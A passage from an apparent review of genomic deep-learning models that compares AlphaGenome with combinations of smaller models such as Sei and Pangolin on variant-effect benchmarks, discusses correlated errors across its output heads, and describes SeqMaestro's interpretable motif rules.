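The best evidence against a single model comes from a benchmark of genomic models. *GUANinE v1.1 reveals complementarity of supervised and genomic language models* (Robson and Ioannidis, 2026) tested how well models separate pathogenic from benign non-coding variants in ClinVar. The test set has about 12,000 variants, all on chromosome 22, and nearly half are pathogenic.

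They combined two existing models, Sei and the splicing model Pangolin, by adding their scores. Sei predicts 21,907 tracks of chromatin data from 4 kb of DNA. Scores are out of 100.

| Model | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sei | 4 kb | 50.85 |
| Variant's annotated category only | None | 76.74 |
| Conservation across vertebrates (phyloP) | None | 81.51 |
| Pangolin | About 10 kb | 85.63 |
| AlphaGenome | 1 Mb | 93.17 |
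| Sei and Pangolin together | About 10 kb | 95.13 |

Sei does poorly alone, but adding it to Pangolin raises the score by 9.5 points. This is further evidence that several readouts are better than one, and it shows that they don't have to come from the same network, at least for this task.

Robson and Ioannidis suggest that AlphaGenome's success here may come largely from combining splicing with other functional data. They also see the result as consistent with earlier findings that models with long inputs do not fully use distant DNA. They credit AlphaGenome's method of turning tracks into variant scores, because they applied the same approach to Sei.

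However, the long input has little chance to help on this benchmark, because most of the pathogenic variants are at splice sites, where the sequence that matters is mostly nearby. Most of the benign variants are elsewhere in introns, so using the variant's category alone scores 76.74. Robson and Ioannidis themselves say that the test measures performance on a subset of ClinVar rich in splicing variants, rather than pathogenicity in general.

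The AlphaGenome entry is labelled "K562", which suggests that its score used tracks from that leukaemia cell line, and other tissues might have added information. But AlphaGenome's developers used chromosome 22 among others when they chose their scoring methods, which could have helped the model slightly. The two-point lead is also small for a test on a single chromosome. The safest reading is that the two approaches perform about equally well on these variants.

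Sei was also trained jointly on thousands of tracks, and it has nearly 900 million weights, about twice as many as AlphaGenome. The result is therefore evidence against putting splicing and chromatin in the same network, but not against joint training in general.

In the benchmark's other tasks, Sei also did well at predicting which DNA is accessible across many cell types. It scored 70.5, compared with 64.9 for Enformer and 70.7 for Borzoi, although their inputs are about 50 and 130 times longer. Robson and Ioannidis conclude that a longer input takes computation that developers could use for more weights. This is compatible with the finding that AlphaGenome works best with 1 Mb, because the AlphaGenome ablation changed only the input length, while Sei, Enformer and Borzoi differ in many ways, and because accessibility depends mainly on nearby DNA.

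### What a single model offers

A single model is more convenient because running AlphaGenome twice, once for each allele, replaces running several programs with different inputs and cell types. Its RNA and accessibility predictions for HepG2 cells, for example, share coordinates, and quantile scores make them comparable.

It is less clear that using one model for all the readouts saves computation. Sei needs about 1/300 of the computation that Enformer needs for one prediction. Robson and Ioannidis consider AlphaGenome practical for scoring a few thousand variants but not for experiments that need millions of predictions. The AlphaGenome Atlas, released a month after their paper, removes much of this difficulty for single-letter changes, but not for experiments that combine several mutations.

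The most important difference is that AlphaGenome can link a variant to a gene 50 kb away, while Sei and Pangolin can't because their inputs are too short to include both. CRISPRi experiments support many of the links AlphaGenome predicts between enhancers and genes. A fairer comparison would add Borzoi to Sei and Pangolin, since it takes a longer input than either and predicts RNA.

A combination of smaller models ranks variants near splice sites at least as well as AlphaGenome does, but AlphaGenome has an advantage in tracing a variant's effect from a distant enhancer to a gene and its RNA. Google DeepMind also combines models in its AVI score, which adds AlphaMissense and evolutionary conservation to AlphaGenome's predictions.

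### When the readouts agree

AlphaGenome's readouts often agree, but they are not separate pieces of evidence, because every output head depends on the same shared layers. If those layers process a harmless sequence as if it were an important motif, the model may wrongly predict changes in accessibility, histone marks and RNA together.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is an even chance that a variant weakens an enhancer, and AlphaGenome predicts less accessibility, less H3K27ac and less RNA. Suppose also that each prediction is four times as likely if the variant weakens the enhancer as if it does not. If the three predictions had independent errors, the odds that the variant weakens the enhancer would rise to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 98%. If their errors always occurred together, the second and third predictions would add no evidence, and the odds would be only 4 to 1, or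 80%. The actual probability is probably between these two values.

Separately trained specialised models would have more independent errors, which is a reason to use them as a check. They would still share some errors, because many of them learned from the same ENCODE experiments. A laboratory measurement is much stronger confirmation.

The heads also work largely in parallel. In a cell, a transcription factor may open an enhancer, which then raises a gene's transcription. AlphaGenome does not calculate these steps in order. It first computes the embeddings, and almost every head then makes its predictions from them without using another head's output. If the accessibility head were changed so that it predicted closed chromatin everywhere, the predicted RNA would stay the same.

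Only the splice junction head uses another head's predictions. When the software scores a variant, this head takes some of its candidate splice sites from the splice site head's predictions. The predicted contact map is a final output like the rest, so changing it would not affect the predicted RNA. However, the grid of paired segments used to predict the map does affect attention, and through it all the other readouts.

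Predictions that a variant closes chromatin and lowers RNA therefore do not show that the closed chromatin causes the drop in RNA. In silico mutagenesis can show that the same DNA letters matter for both predictions, which makes a common mechanism plausible. It can't show what would happen to the RNA if the motif were broken but the chromatin stayed open. Nagai and colleagues argue more generally that models trained on observations tend to learn coarse statistical associations, and they recommend training on experiments that deliberately change DNA.

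Disagreement between readouts is also hard to interpret. If predicted accessibility falls sharply at an enhancer but predicted RNA does not change, other enhancers may be compensating, or AlphaGenome may be underestimating the effect on RNA because the enhancer is far from the gene.

### Turning predictions into rules

To understand how a sequence works, a biologist needs rules, such as "two of these motifs within 30 letters of each other activate the enhancer", but can't read them directly from AlphaGenome's weights. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding such rules by fitting small, readable models to DNA sequences. Some of the features in these models are simple, such as how often a short sequence occurs. A large language model proposes more complex features, and the software tests whether they improve the predictions.

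They applied the method to 8,684 stretches of DNA, half accessible in the embryonic brain and half in the embryonic limb. Each stretch was 256 letters long and lay more than 2 kb from any annotated transcription start site. The task was to tell the brain sequences from the limb sequences.

| Information used | auROC |
|---|---|
| Ten sequence features chosen by SeqMaestro | 0.742 |
| Ten of AlphaGenome's predicted ChIP-seq tracks | 0.888 |
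| All 1,617 of AlphaGenome's predicted tracks for DNA-binding and related proteins | 0.949 |

AlphaGenome's predictions were much more accurate, but the sequence features were easier to relate to known biology. Features associated with the brain included TAAT, which resembles homeodomain factor motifs, and ACAAAG, which resembles SOX factor motifs. Both families play a part in brain development. None of the ten selected AlphaGenome tracks was for either family. The ten included tracks for RNA polymerase II and for TAF1 and RAD21, proteins found in nearly all cells.

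The most predictive readouts may therefore show little about which factors make a tissue different. Many of AlphaGenome's tracks rise and fall together, so a method that selects only ten may select a track that reflects general activity instead of the one for the responsible factor, even if AlphaGenome has learned the relevant motifs.

Saveliev and colleagues then looked for rules behind one of AlphaGenome's predictions, the amount of a form of RNA polymerase II in neural cells. A model with ten sequence features explained 17% of the variation in the prediction (R² = 0.170). A more flexible model that could use all the candidate features explained only 19.8%, so the simplicity of the ten-feature model was not the main limitation. Missing context was probably a bigger one, because AlphaGenome received 16,384 letters of DNA for each prediction and SeqMaestro received only the central 256.

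The selected features included TGACA, which resembles the core of the motif for MEIS factors, and GGCAAC, which resembles half of the motif for RFX factors. Both families are reasonable candidates because some of their members are active in the developing brain. But the rules describe a small part of AlphaGenome's behaviour, and a short motif can match several related proteins. Mutating the MEIS-like sites in neural cells and measuring the polymerase there would test whether cells follow the same rule.
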